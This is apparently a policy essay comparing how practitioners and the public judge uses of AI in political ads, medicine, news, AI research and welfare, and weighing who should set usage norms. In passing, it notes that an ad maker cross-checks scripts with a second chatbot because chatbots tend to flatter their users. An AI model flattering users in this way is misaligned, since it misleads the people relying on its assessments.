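Most Americans want to know when their healthcare provider uses AI, even for administrative tasks. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random. In that survey, 81% wanted their provider to tell them if AI helps make a diagnosis, 72% if it takes notes during an appointment and 56% if it schedules one.

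As with campaign adverts, people may want to be told when AI is used in their care without objecting to it. The Pew and Ohio State surveys together suggest that a large majority want to be told and a large minority are open to the use itself, but neither survey shows which medical tasks people would refuse to let AI do.

Doctors seem less interested in disclosure than the public, although nobody asked them directly. The American Medical Association had physicians rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and new requirements to disclose AI to patients came last, at 4.8, just behind new requirements for patient consent. These rankings are not directly comparable with Pew's finding that 72% of adults consider disclosure extremely or very important. A doctor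 who already tells every patient about AI could still rank disclosure last, because telling patients does not make the software more reliable.

Many patients don't know whether their care has involved uses of AI they would object to. In a Pew survey, 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were unsure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken, given how many physicians report using AI.

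Physicians and the public both want more influence over the use of AI in medical care. Among physicians, 55% want their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% want to be responsible for its adoption. Among the public, 63% want more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% are comfortable with the say they have. These wishes conflict when a doctor wants to use a tool and the patient refuses.

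Doctors can be more wary than the public when patients use AI themselves. In the association's survey, 49% of physicians would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret pathology results, 46% said the same about radiology results, and 37% about laboratory results. Yet among Americans who use chatbots, 39% use them to help understand lab results and 50% to work out what is causing symptoms, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).

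Doctors have reason to be cautious, since they know how easily an untrained reader can misunderstand a scan. But patients could give a similar reason for wanting to know when doctors rely on AI. People may also be more relaxed about their own use of AI than about other people's. Whatever the reason, doctors' caution here shows that medical professionals are not always the more permissive group.

### Journalists and their audiences

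The public's views on AI in journalism are well documented, but few studies compare them directly with journalists' views. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by humans. This fell to 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, 21% for news made mostly by AI with human oversight, and 12% for news made entirely by AI.

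The institute calls this a "comfort gap". It is best measured from 62%, because only that share of people are comfortable with news that involves no AI. Some help from AI lowers comfort by 19 points, and giving AI the leading role lowers it by another 22. Biały and colleagues noticed a related pattern in their review, where people tended to support AI that adds to human abilities but were more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgment.

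As in campaigns, people mind AI less when it is used in the background. The Reuters Institute found that 55% of respondents were comfortable with journalists using it to correct spelling and grammar, and 53% with using it for translation. Only 30% were comfortable with AI rewriting stories for different audiences, 26% with it creating a realistic image where no photograph exists, and 19% with artificial presenters or authors.

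Trust in the news organization may matter as much as the task. A third of respondents thought journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. Among people who strongly trust the news, 57% thought so, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Two people can therefore judge the same use differently because they make different assumptions about how carefully the newsroom checks AI output.

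Researchers in Australia spent three years holding interviews and focus groups with journalists and audience members in seven countries. The ADM+S Centre's *Generative AI is already being used in journalism* (2025) reports that both groups were concerned about how news organizations use or might use AI. Audience members were most comfortable with behind-the-scenes work, such as transcribing interviews or suggesting ways to cover a topic. A majority also accepted AI animation of historical images, which suggests they did not object to every visible use.

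Participants were more comfortable with a use of AI when they had used it for something similar. People who blurred their backgrounds on video calls, for example, were largely comfortable with journalists blurring parts of an image. This seems to conflict with Christoffersen's finding that people familiar with technology were less tolerant of synthetic campaign material. Perhaps using a harmless tool reassures people about that tool, while general technical knowledge makes them more alert to deception. The focus groups are too small to show whether this explanation is right.

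None of the news studies cited here gave journalists and audiences the same list of uses, so they cannot establish that journalists are stricter about any use. If journalists are stricter about anything, it could be personalized news, because an editor may worry that the public no longer reads the same story, while a reader may enjoy a version written to suit them. In interviews for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), several practitioners connected personalization for audiences with journalism's public responsibility, though one of them thought personalized versions could make news accessible to more people. Audiences also seem unenthusiastic, since only 30% are comfortable with AI rewriting stories for different readers.

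Newsrooms' use of AI is another sign of what they find acceptable. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classified about 9% of recent newspaper articles as wholly or partly AI-generated, using Pangram, an AI-writing detector that can misjudge articles. The researchers also looked at reporters whose earlier work appeared human-written but whose newer work appeared to involve AI. They emailed all of those with public email addresses, and none replied. Their silence is weak evidence about their ethics, and editors or owners may have chosen the tools. Among smaller outlets, a few used AI heavily while many others used little or none, so the 9% figure doesn't show a norm that journalists share.

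Readers may also mind missing labels less in news than in campaigns. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which audiences wanted transparency about AI but trusted established news organizations to use it responsibly without explaining every detail. For routine tasks, people often preferred a general statement of the organization's policy to a label on each article. Most voters, however, want campaigns to always disclose AI. Readers can judge a newspaper's reputation over years, whereas many campaigns disband after election day.

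### AI researchers and the public

Pew's paired surveys of AI experts and the public found both the largest disagreements and some of the clearest agreement. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts surveyed in the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It could not weight their answers to match the whole profession because nobody has a reliable count of its members.

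Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also much more likely to think AI would benefit them personally (76% to 24%), which is unsurprising because many of them work in a field that grows as AI succeeds.

The experts were no more optimistic than the public on some topics. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections, and few expected it to be good for news. Similar shares of each group were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and biased decisions (55% of both). Experts were more pessimistic about some jobs, with 62% expecting fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

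Despite their optimism, 56% of the experts worried more that government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much, as did about six in ten of the public. Similar shares wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, at 57% of experts and 55% of the public. Someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think it powerful enough to need strict rules.

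The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A lawmaker who consults AI experts could get quite different advice depending on which ones respond.

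Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the gap in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. According to the interview's summary, the public fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can control it. Those fears concern the technology as a whole, so they are little evidence of whether people would accept a doctor using it to write notes.

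In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions about their expectations for AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff and 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

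This is a vendor survey, and Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in the technology they were assessing. The method also differed between the two groups, as Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains. The 10,980 members of the public came from an online opt-in panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from the percentages. The 1,334 staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Counting the unsure as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would put the public's figure at about 31% to 34% and widen the gap.

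Despite this gap, Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Staff would not necessarily permit more uses of AI, since a person who expects rapid progress may want rules sooner.

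### Are professionals more permissive?

The table compares the main findings. "Same questions" means that researchers put the same or nearly the same wording to both groups.

| Sector | Groups | Same questions | Size and direction of the gap | Points of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | AAPC consultants and likely voters | No | 40% of consultants and 80% of voters disapprove of a disclosed voice clone | Fabrication is worst and back-office work does least harm |
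| Medicine, matched survey (Saasouh and colleagues) | 382 self-described physicians and 760 other adults | Yes | No significant overall difference | About 30% of each prefer doctors and AI working together |
| Medicine, separate surveys (American Medical Association, Yam and colleagues) | 1,692 physicians and 3,488 adults | No | Unknown | Both want more say over its adoption or use |
| News (ADM+S Centre) | Journalists and audiences | No common list of uses | Unknown | Both are concerned about AI in news |
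| AI research (McClain and colleagues) | 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults | Yes | Experts are 39 points more likely to expect a positive effect on the country | Elections, news, regulation and personal control |
| AI company (Sacher and colleagues) | 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 adults | Mostly | Staff are 52 points more likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | What AI can do now |

Campaign consultants are more permissive about AI than the public, but the same can't be said of professionals in general. In medicine, the only matched survey found no overall difference, though its sample is too doubtful to show that there is none, and doctors are wary of some of the ways patients use AI. In news, nobody has measured the gap properly. AI experts and Anthropic's staff are clearly more optimistic than the public, but optimism is a forecast rather than a judgment about what should be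 allowed, and the experts in Pew's survey wanted regulation to nearly the same degree as the public.

A lawmaker therefore cannot assume that following professional opinion will produce looser rules. Doctors might write a stricter rule than the public would on patients' use of AI to read scans. They might prefer a looser rule on disclosing the use of AI in medical notes, but the surveys of doctors don't show whether they would.

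## The case for practitioners' judgment

The case for letting practitioners set usage norms depends on what they know, not on whether they are stricter or looser than everyone else. People who do a job know what a tool contributes to it, which harms actually occur, how they would do the work without AI, and which rules they could follow.

### What consultants know about their own work

In *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026), the political ad maker Trent Wisecup describes giving Google's Gemini 125 award-winning adverts and now revising each script for a big campaign until Gemini grades it an A. Because chatbots tend to flatter their users, Wisecup then asks Anthropic's Claude to grade the same script. A script good enough for a client used to take about five minutes, and the new process has added hours to Wisecup's working week.

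Wisecup describes a process in which a person leads the writing and AI mostly criticizes it. A legislator drafting a rule on "AI-generated" adverts might not have this process in mind, so the rule would have to specify whether it counts as AI-generated.

Practitioners also learn where the tools fail. A strategist at the firm 3D Strategic Research told NOTUS, a news outlet, that AI is not yet good enough to classify answers to open-ended poll questions but has great potential for drafting questionnaires and analysing data. In Campaigns & Elections' *The Ethics of AI in Political Creative*, Hillary Lehr, who runs the campaign software company Quiller, warned against uploading material about candidates to general-purpose chatbots because their privacy terms are too weak. Few voters answering a poll about deepfakes would think of that risk. Lehr also had a commercial interest in giving the warning,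 since Quiller sells campaigns an alternative.

The consultant who told AAPC that AI dramatizations are ethically no different from actors was comparing AI with what campaigns already do. If a campaign may hire an actor to play a worried nurse, it is hard to see why it should not be allowed to generate the nurse with AI. Commentators writing for Harvard's Ash Center made the same comparison about a fake image of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci and called such uses "fairly innocuous".

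The comparison with hired actors works best for invented characters. A generated nurse misleads viewers no more than an actor playing one, so anyone who objects only to the generated nurse needs a reason other than deception. But most consultants call fictional voter testimonials unethical even with disclosure, so they don't fully accept the argument themselves. The comparison works less well for real people, because viewers can usually tell that an actor playing Chuck Schumer is not Schumer. Nicolas Magalhaes, the consultant who objected to the Schumer video, told the panel covered by Campaigns & Elections that campaigns have always clipped and remixed their opponents' words, but "at least they actually spoke those words".

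Consultants' most detailed argument is about whether rules are workable. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that political adverts on television and radio disclose AI-generated content. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) objected that the definition was broad enough to cover routine retouching. In its example, a campaign that used an AI tool to recolour its candidate's hair would have to disclose this, but a rival that attacked the candidate using deceptive stock photographs and ordinary editing software would not. AAPC also estimated that the notice would take about four seconds. With the sponsorship statement that adverts already carry, that would use nearly eight seconds of a thirty-second advert.

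Two adverts from 2026 support the complaint about breadth. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one from the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which an AI-generated Tooth Fairy runs short of cash. In Michigan, a political action committee used AI to fabricate a family photograph of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed with a podcaster and four women in niqabs. A disclosure rule triggered by the use of AI would treat the two adverts alike, and the Michigan advert would comply because it already carried a written and a spoken notice.

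Practitioners also anticipated a problem that some legislators missed. Courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws lacked exemptions for satire, according to Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. When AAPC (2023) adopted its own ban on deepfakes, it promised to protect satire and parody, which are an ordinary part of its members' work.

These examples are good reasons for legislators to consult ad makers before they define anything, but weaker reasons for letting ad makers make the final decision, since a narrower definition would resolve the hair example. AAPC also worries that a notice risks "poisoning the well" for an advert, which is a concern about persuasion rather than workability. If voters find an advert less persuasive once they know that AI made it, then either the notice misleads them or the information matters to them, and nobody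 can tell which from experience of making adverts.

### Experience without credentials

Political consultants need no degree or licence, but their experience may still make them experts. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argue that participation in technical decisions that affect the public should extend to people with relevant experience, whether or not they have credentials. Referring these decisions to the widest democratic process risks paralysis, while relying on the best expert advice invites popular opposition. Collins and Evans call this dilemma the problem of legitimacy. It leads to the problem of extension, which is how far participation should extend beyond certified scientists.

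One of Collins and Evans's main examples is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills in 1986. Government scientists advised on restrictions without understanding how hill sheep graze or how upland farms operate. The farmers understood both but struggled to be heard. Collins and Evans regard them as uncertified experts rather than laypeople.

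The farmers had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the work competently without being able to do it. A consultant who has made adverts for twenty years has contributory expertise, and a reporter who has covered campaigns for years may have interactional expertise. By this reasoning, both can offer useful judgments about how a labelling rule would work.

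The farmers are an awkward example for anyone who wants to rely on practitioners alone, because they were also the people the restrictions hurt. If their experience counted, so should that of a benefit claimant who has spent years dealing with an agency's software. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's later book, also lists "ubiquitous discrimination", the book's term for the ability to judge between politicians or between salespeople, which people acquire by growing up in a democratic society. Voters use this ability when they decide whether a political advert is fair, so under Collins and Evans's theory they have some expertise too.

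The theory also has a limited scope. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in the same line of research, considers what entitles citizens to join the "technical phase" of a public decision, and rejects the idea that invoking interactional expertise is enough. Whether voters should have to put up with cloned voices is mostly not a technical question, unlike how long a notice must stay on screen for people to read it.

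### Autonomy in exchange for responsibility

Professions usually want to set their own standards rather than just be consulted. Sociologists often describe self-regulation as a bargain in which society lets a profession decide who may practise and what counts as good work, because outsiders can't easily judge either. In return, the profession agrees to train its members, put the public's interests ahead of their income, and punish members who put income first.

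Some professions have kept their guidance on AI up to date. In April 2026 a committee of the pollsters' association, AAPOR (2026), proposed new disclosure duties in its code of ethics, partly because of AI. It also proposed that the association no longer review the code only on a fixed five-year cycle. The public relations society PRSA (2026) published guidance on AI in 2023 and updated it in 2025.

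AAPC's members sign a code of ten pledges every year, including promises to refrain from false or misleading attacks and to document any criticism of an opponent "accurately and fully" (AAPC publishes the full text). The association's ban on deepfakes is stricter than most state laws because it also covers labelled ones. AAPC bars deepfake adverts from its awards and encourages broadcasters and platforms to refuse them. Members also pledge not to support any organization that uses practices the code forbids. Read literally, that pledge would stop a member from working for a party committee that had made a deepfake.

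Enforcement is much weaker than the pledges. According to AAPC, its ethics committee can reprimand or censure members, take away awards and leadership positions, and suspend or expel them. But unlike a doctor who loses a medical licence, a consultant expelled by AAPC can keep working for the same clients. Anyone may file a complaint within 180 days of learning about the conduct, but they must supply enough detail themselves because AAPC is "not an investigative body". The process is confidential unless AAPC chooses to publish something. There is no known public case of AAPC disciplining a member over AI. It may have reprimanded some in private, but a private reprimand can't reassure voters or show other consultants which uses AAPC considers unacceptable.

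The best-known test came in January 2024, when a consultant working for Dean Phillips's presidential campaign hired someone to clone Joe Biden's voice for a robocall urging people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary (KEYT). AAPC (2024) condemned the call "if these facts are verified" and told consultants to follow its code. It announced no sanction and didn't say whether the consultant was a member.

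A University of Texas team interviewed candidates, strategists and technology vendors before the 2024 election for *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (Woolley and Trauthig, 2024). Most interviewees said they followed "unwritten" guidelines: don't spread false content, don't mislead people about how to vote, and make it clear when people are dealing with AI.

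The interviewees also said they could bend these guidelines and would when needed. They disagreed about what the guidelines required. Some were excited about AI avatars that could speak for candidates who were busy elsewhere, while others called such avatars misleading. Woolley and Trauthig concluded that self-regulation will not prevent malicious uses and called for federal penalties for harms such as voter suppression, fraud and defamation. They did not want to ban the technology from politics, because they were more worried about the people who misuse it. Interviewees most often described mundane uses such as data analysis.

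*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), which drew on 20 interviews with consultants, vendors and others, reported that most misuse of generative AI in 2024 did not come from campaigns. A defender of self-regulation could take that as a success, but PolitiFact cites November 2025 research suggesting that campaigns held back because they feared a bad reaction from the media and the public. Interviews also can't measure how often people bend a norm, and none of the interviewees admitted to using AI for manipulation.

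That fear seems to have faded. Solender reports that, by the Wesleyan Media Project's count, campaigns and outside groups had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated adverts by 11 October 2026. Not all of them were deepfakes, and nobody has counted how many came from AAPC members. Still, a consultant told Woolley and Trauthig in 2024 that "the really extremely bad stuff is coming in 2026".

### When people judge tools they profit from

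One objection to practitioners' judgment is that they make money from the tools they judge. In VICE's *AI Political Ads Are Here*, a Republican ad maker expected to lose a Senate candidate's business because a competitor had pitched an advert with an AI-generated version of the candidate's voice. The ad maker hadn't known this was possible. Someone in that position has a much stronger incentive to learn the technique than to ask whether voters would mind it.

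Even public criticism can help a campaign. When Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying things Ossoff had never said, some fellow Republicans objected and news outlets across the country covered it. An ad maker quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* recommended AI-generated content for this kind of free attention, arguing that "most press is good press".

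Defenders can reply that consultants also have an interest in restraint. Emily Karrs, a creative director at the agency IMGE, told Campaigns & Elections that campaigns are "in the trust business" and that the most damaging thing people can say about a candidate is that they are fake. This concern would deter deception if voters usually noticed and punished it, but the experiments by Jungherr and colleagues found almost no penalty for parties.

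A better reply is that everyone who might write the rules has an interest in them. Legislators are candidates too, and an incumbent may welcome a law that makes attack adverts harder to produce. James Talarico, who tried to ban campaign deepfakes as a Texas legislator, became a frequent target of them when he ran for the Senate in 2026. He may still be right about deepfakes, as a consultant may be right about hair colour. If having an interest disqualified people, nobody would be left to decide. But this reply only shows that consultants have as much claim to be heard as other interested groups, which is a reason to let them take part in the decision but not to let them make it alone.

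### When common practice is careless

A profession can also be sincere and still have low standards. The Second Circuit faced this problem in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two coal barges had sunk in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that might have kept them in port. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, and the owners argued that they had done no worse than others in the trade.

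Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument that following a trade's common practice always counts as reasonable care. He accepted that it usually does, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said courts must decide what care is required, and that some precautions are so important that a trade can't excuse their absence by pointing out that everyone omits them.

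The equivalent precaution for a campaign might be a label that viewers can't miss, or a record that the candidate agreed to the cloning. If so, a campaign that skipped the precaution couldn't defend itself by saying that few campaigns take it.

Practitioners can reply that Hand kept custom as the normal standard. A federal court in Ohio read the case that way in 1972, holding that the law overrides an industry's custom only when later technology makes the custom negligent (passage reproduced by the legal database vLex). Courts have traditionally deferred even more to doctors.

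Hand's reasoning also relied on practitioners. Some tug owners had already fitted radios, and Hand took this as evidence that they were right and the others were too lax. A legislator could likewise require all campaign consultants to label their adverts, as some already always do.

*The T. J. Hooper* is less helpful when people disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent. Nobody doubts that a sunken barge is a loss, but many consultants don't think a labelled voice clone harms anyone, and comparing them with the most careful members of their trade won't settle whether they are right.

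### Whether persuaders understand their audience

Consultants might claim to know voters as well as they know adverts. That knowledge would let them say with some authority which uses of AI mislead people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested a related skill in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. In a large survey experiment, they measured how far 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues changed people's opinions. They then asked members of the public and professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict the results.

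Professionals and the public both did barely better than chance. The professionals knew that most messages achieve little, while the public expected much larger effects than the messages had. Once the researchers allowed for the public's overestimates, the professionals were not meaningfully better at picking out the persuasive messages.

*Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, found that academics and behavioural science practitioners forecast more accurately than laypeople. The 1,034 participants predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks, and all three groups overestimated the effects. The study covered far fewer messages, all on one topic, and its practitioners specialized in changing behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about campaign consultants.

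Consultants can fairly answer that they test their adverts rather than rely on intuition, and they increasingly use AI to do it. Republican campaigns use software that predicts how voters will respond to an advert, according to Axios, and one platform, MiroFish, forecasts public opinion with simulated people. Wisecup builds a simulated man and woman of the kind a candidate needs to win over, with jobs, hometowns and AI-generated portraits, and thinks the results "rival the best focus groups I've ever sat in". That is one user's impression, and a simulated voter can't raise an objection that the software didn't predict.

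Even a perfect test of this kind would be the wrong basis for setting norms, because it would measure only whether a technique such as a cloned voice wins votes. Those voters might still object if they knew how the campaign had won them. Broockman and colleagues did not study such objections either, so their results cast doubt on consultants' ability to judge what persuades voters but do not show that consultants misjudge what voters find acceptable.

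The practitioners in *The Ethics of AI in Political Creative* disagree among themselves about what is acceptable. Karrs would ask whether voters would trust the campaign more or less if it told them what it had done. Lehr considers the candidate's consent important. Bernadette Herrera, a senior designer at Trilogy Interactive, considered it "very unethical" to create a candidate's voice for something the candidate had only written, and compared it to fabricating evidence. Under Lehr's test, using a cloned voice to read a candidate's own statement could be acceptable, but Herrera would rule it out. More experience of making adverts is unlikely to settle their disagreement, because it is about what a campaign owes its listeners, and the listeners have at least as good a claim to answer that.

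## The case for the public and for the people directly affected

Listeners can claim authority over the use of a cloned voice on two grounds. One is that people should consent to the rules they live under, which gives authority to the general public. The other is that people harmed by a use should have a say in it, which gives authority to the people affected.

Writers on AI often treat the case for the public and the case for the people directly affected as one argument. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the premise that public decisions should include input from the people they affect, and concludes that "citizens must have the right to deliberate" about data and algorithms. But these groups only partly overlap. Citizens can vote on welfare policy even if they have never claimed a benefit, and an asylum seeker may have no vote even though an algorithm sorts their application.

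### The people a rule binds and the people it affects

The consent argument comes from theories of the state. Governments can force people to obey, and philosophers since Locke and Rousseau have justified that power partly on the grounds that the people who live under it have political rights. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) call this the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone under a government's authority should have influence over its decisions.

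*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about the constitution Anthropic wrote to set out how its Claude models should behave. It accepts that Anthropic explains its reasoning at length, but argues that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". No democratic body approved the principles, however good they may be.

If the all-subjected principle were applied to one law at a time, political consultants could claim the sole right to decide a law on campaign adverts, because it mostly binds the people who make them. Democracies don't divide up the vote in this way. The political theorist Robert Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that some laws affect some citizens far more than others, yet most people think every citizen should have an equal vote on all of them.

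Under the consent argument, voters give their consent through elections, so a government doesn't have to turn poll results into rules. The elected legislature may leave a matter to a profession. The argument only rules out a profession or a company taking that authority for itself.

The argument that people who bear the effects of AI use should help set its limits rests on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A version appears in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, which required everyone's approval for what affects everyone. Many people credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Most contributors to the collection that Fung and Gray introduce extend it to other bodies, such as companies and charities. This matters for AI because companies and employers write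 many of the norms for its use. For example, OpenAI has no authority over voters, but its policies affect which adverts they hear.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, defines both principles as giving a say to "all and only" the people they describe, and argues that neither is a general answer. The word "only" makes the two principles conflict. Under the all-affected principle, people have no claim to a say in a use of AI that does not affect them, which excludes many of those who answer national polls about campaign adverts.

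### Who counts as affected

Goodin made an influential case for the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). According to a reader's summary of the article, Goodin prefers it to the all-subjected principle because laws often affect people they don't bind. For example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen but changes how much fishermen from other countries can catch.

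Applying the principle requires deciding who belongs in the group that decides, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Goodin argues that no one can identify in advance who a decision will actually affect, because that depends on what the group decides.

Suppose a welfare agency is considering whether to let AI decide housing claims. Some caseworkers will lose their jobs if it does, but nothing will change for them if it doesn't. If only people affected by the decision should have a vote, nobody can tell whether that includes the caseworkers until the vote is over.

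Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision might affect, meaning anyone whose position would change from the present under any possible outcome. The caseworkers, current claimants, people who may claim later and the taxpayers who fund the agency would therefore all have a vote.

But someone also has to choose the options. The agency could have considered hiring more staff or abolishing the benefit, and each added option increases the number of people who could be affected. Goodin accepts that this means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests that people could instead receive compensation under international law for the harm that other countries' decisions do to them.

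Dahl recalled a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. American AI companies raise a similar question, since one company's policy on voice cloning could determine whether a jailed politician's party in Pakistan can broadcast his speech.

In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller argues that theorists have focused too narrowly on who decides. Miller thinks they must settle that question together with which issues are up for decision and whom the decisions will apply to. "Who should decide about AI in welfare?" may have no single answer, because a rule for one agency's sorting software concerns different people than a rule for every automated government decision.

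The boundary problem is much less serious if affected people get influence rather than a vote. Fung and Gray list several weaker forms of influence, including a right to speak at a hearing and a requirement that decision-makers review how a decision would affect people. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "democratic tripwire" that warns when a decision is harming people who have no influence over it. Even without a complete list of everyone it might affect, the welfare agency can see that claimants could lose their rent money and have no say in the choice of software.

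### When claimants and the public want different things

Welfare is a good test of whether the two arguments lead to different answers, because most people pay for benefits and only a minority claim them. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked both groups about AI that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them.

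In each question, participants read how many weeks the AI would save and how many more eligible people it would turn down. They then chose a number from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered from their own position, and the rest answered as they thought someone in the other group would. The researchers ran one study in the United States and another in the United Kingdom, where the questions were about a real benefit, Universal Credit.

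| | United States, February 2022 | United Kingdom, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% were claimants | 1,462, of whom 48% were claimants |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time the AI saves | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections by the AI | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Loss of accuracy that people would trade for one week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
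| Claimants less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide | by 5.9 points | by 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | by 6.4 points | by 4.2 points |
| Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness | by 4.8 points | by 0.9 points (not significant) |

On average, claimants in both countries were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, at every combination of speed and accuracy. The gap was modest, at about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and individuals differed far more. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap. Many claimants must therefore be more willing to accept AI than many non-claimants. An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), called claimants "much less willing"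 to accept AI in welfare. The published version drops "much", which fits the figures better.

Even a modest gap between claimants and non-claimants can matter if a government follows the average opinion. Claimants made up a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average would be about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' position and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that based its AI on a national poll would mostly be following people who don't currently receive benefits.

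A majority of the public could approve of some systems that most claimants reject. The consent argument supports following the public's judgment, since taxpayers fund the agency and elect the people who run it. The argument from cost supports giving claimants' judgments more weight, because they go without money when the system makes a mistake. People who don't claim may judge more impartially, but they also tolerate errors more easily when those errors will affect someone else.

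Even if a sympathetic public tried hard to vote as claimants would want, the British study suggests it would get this somewhat wrong. Participants who predicted the other group's answers earned an extra £0.03 for each prediction within five points of that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, which is small in absolute terms but nearly three quarters of the gap they were trying to estimate. Claimants showed no significant bias when predicting non-claimants' answers. The study found no evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits before or expected to claim soon.

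Claimants don't always understand the other group better. In the 2022 American study they were also significantly wrong, though there were fewer of them and participants weren't paid for accurate answers. Dong and colleagues ran a third study in December 2024, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how much speed and accuracy mattered to claimants, with an error of 4.9 points for accuracy. Claimants were not significantly wrong about how much speed mattered to non-claimants, but they underestimated how much accuracy mattered to them by 8.0 points, a larger error than non-claimants made.

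In the third study, claimants gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half as much weight, so a greater fear of errors may not explain their reluctance. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that non-claimants fail to recognize, but the study can't identify it. Every option was an AI system, so the study also doesn't measure whether claimants would prefer a human. None of the three studies surveyed caseworkers, so they show a difference between affected people and the public but not where practitioners stand.

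### What doctors must tell their patients

Courts have already given patients, rather than the medical profession, the say over how much doctors must tell them about the risks of treatment.

In 1954 John Bolam, a car salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the seizure dislocated both his hips and fractured his pelvis. Bolam sued, arguing among other things that the doctor should have warned him about fractures. The expert witnesses disagreed about both the technique and the warning, according to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), by the doctors' defence organization MDDUS. One psychiatrist said that full details "may drive a patient away".

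In the 1957 Bolam case, the judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Under this rule, known as the Bolam test, professional opinion set the standard for what doctors told patients as well as how they treated them.

In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), an American federal appeals court rejected the rule that doctors must disclose a risk only if local doctors customarily do so. Most American courts that had considered the issue followed that rule at the time. The *Canterbury* court doubted that any such custom existed, because patients vary so much, and suspected that medical witnesses might present their own opinions as custom. Its more basic objection was that the choice of treatment belongs to the patient, so doctors can't have the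 final say over what information the patient gets.

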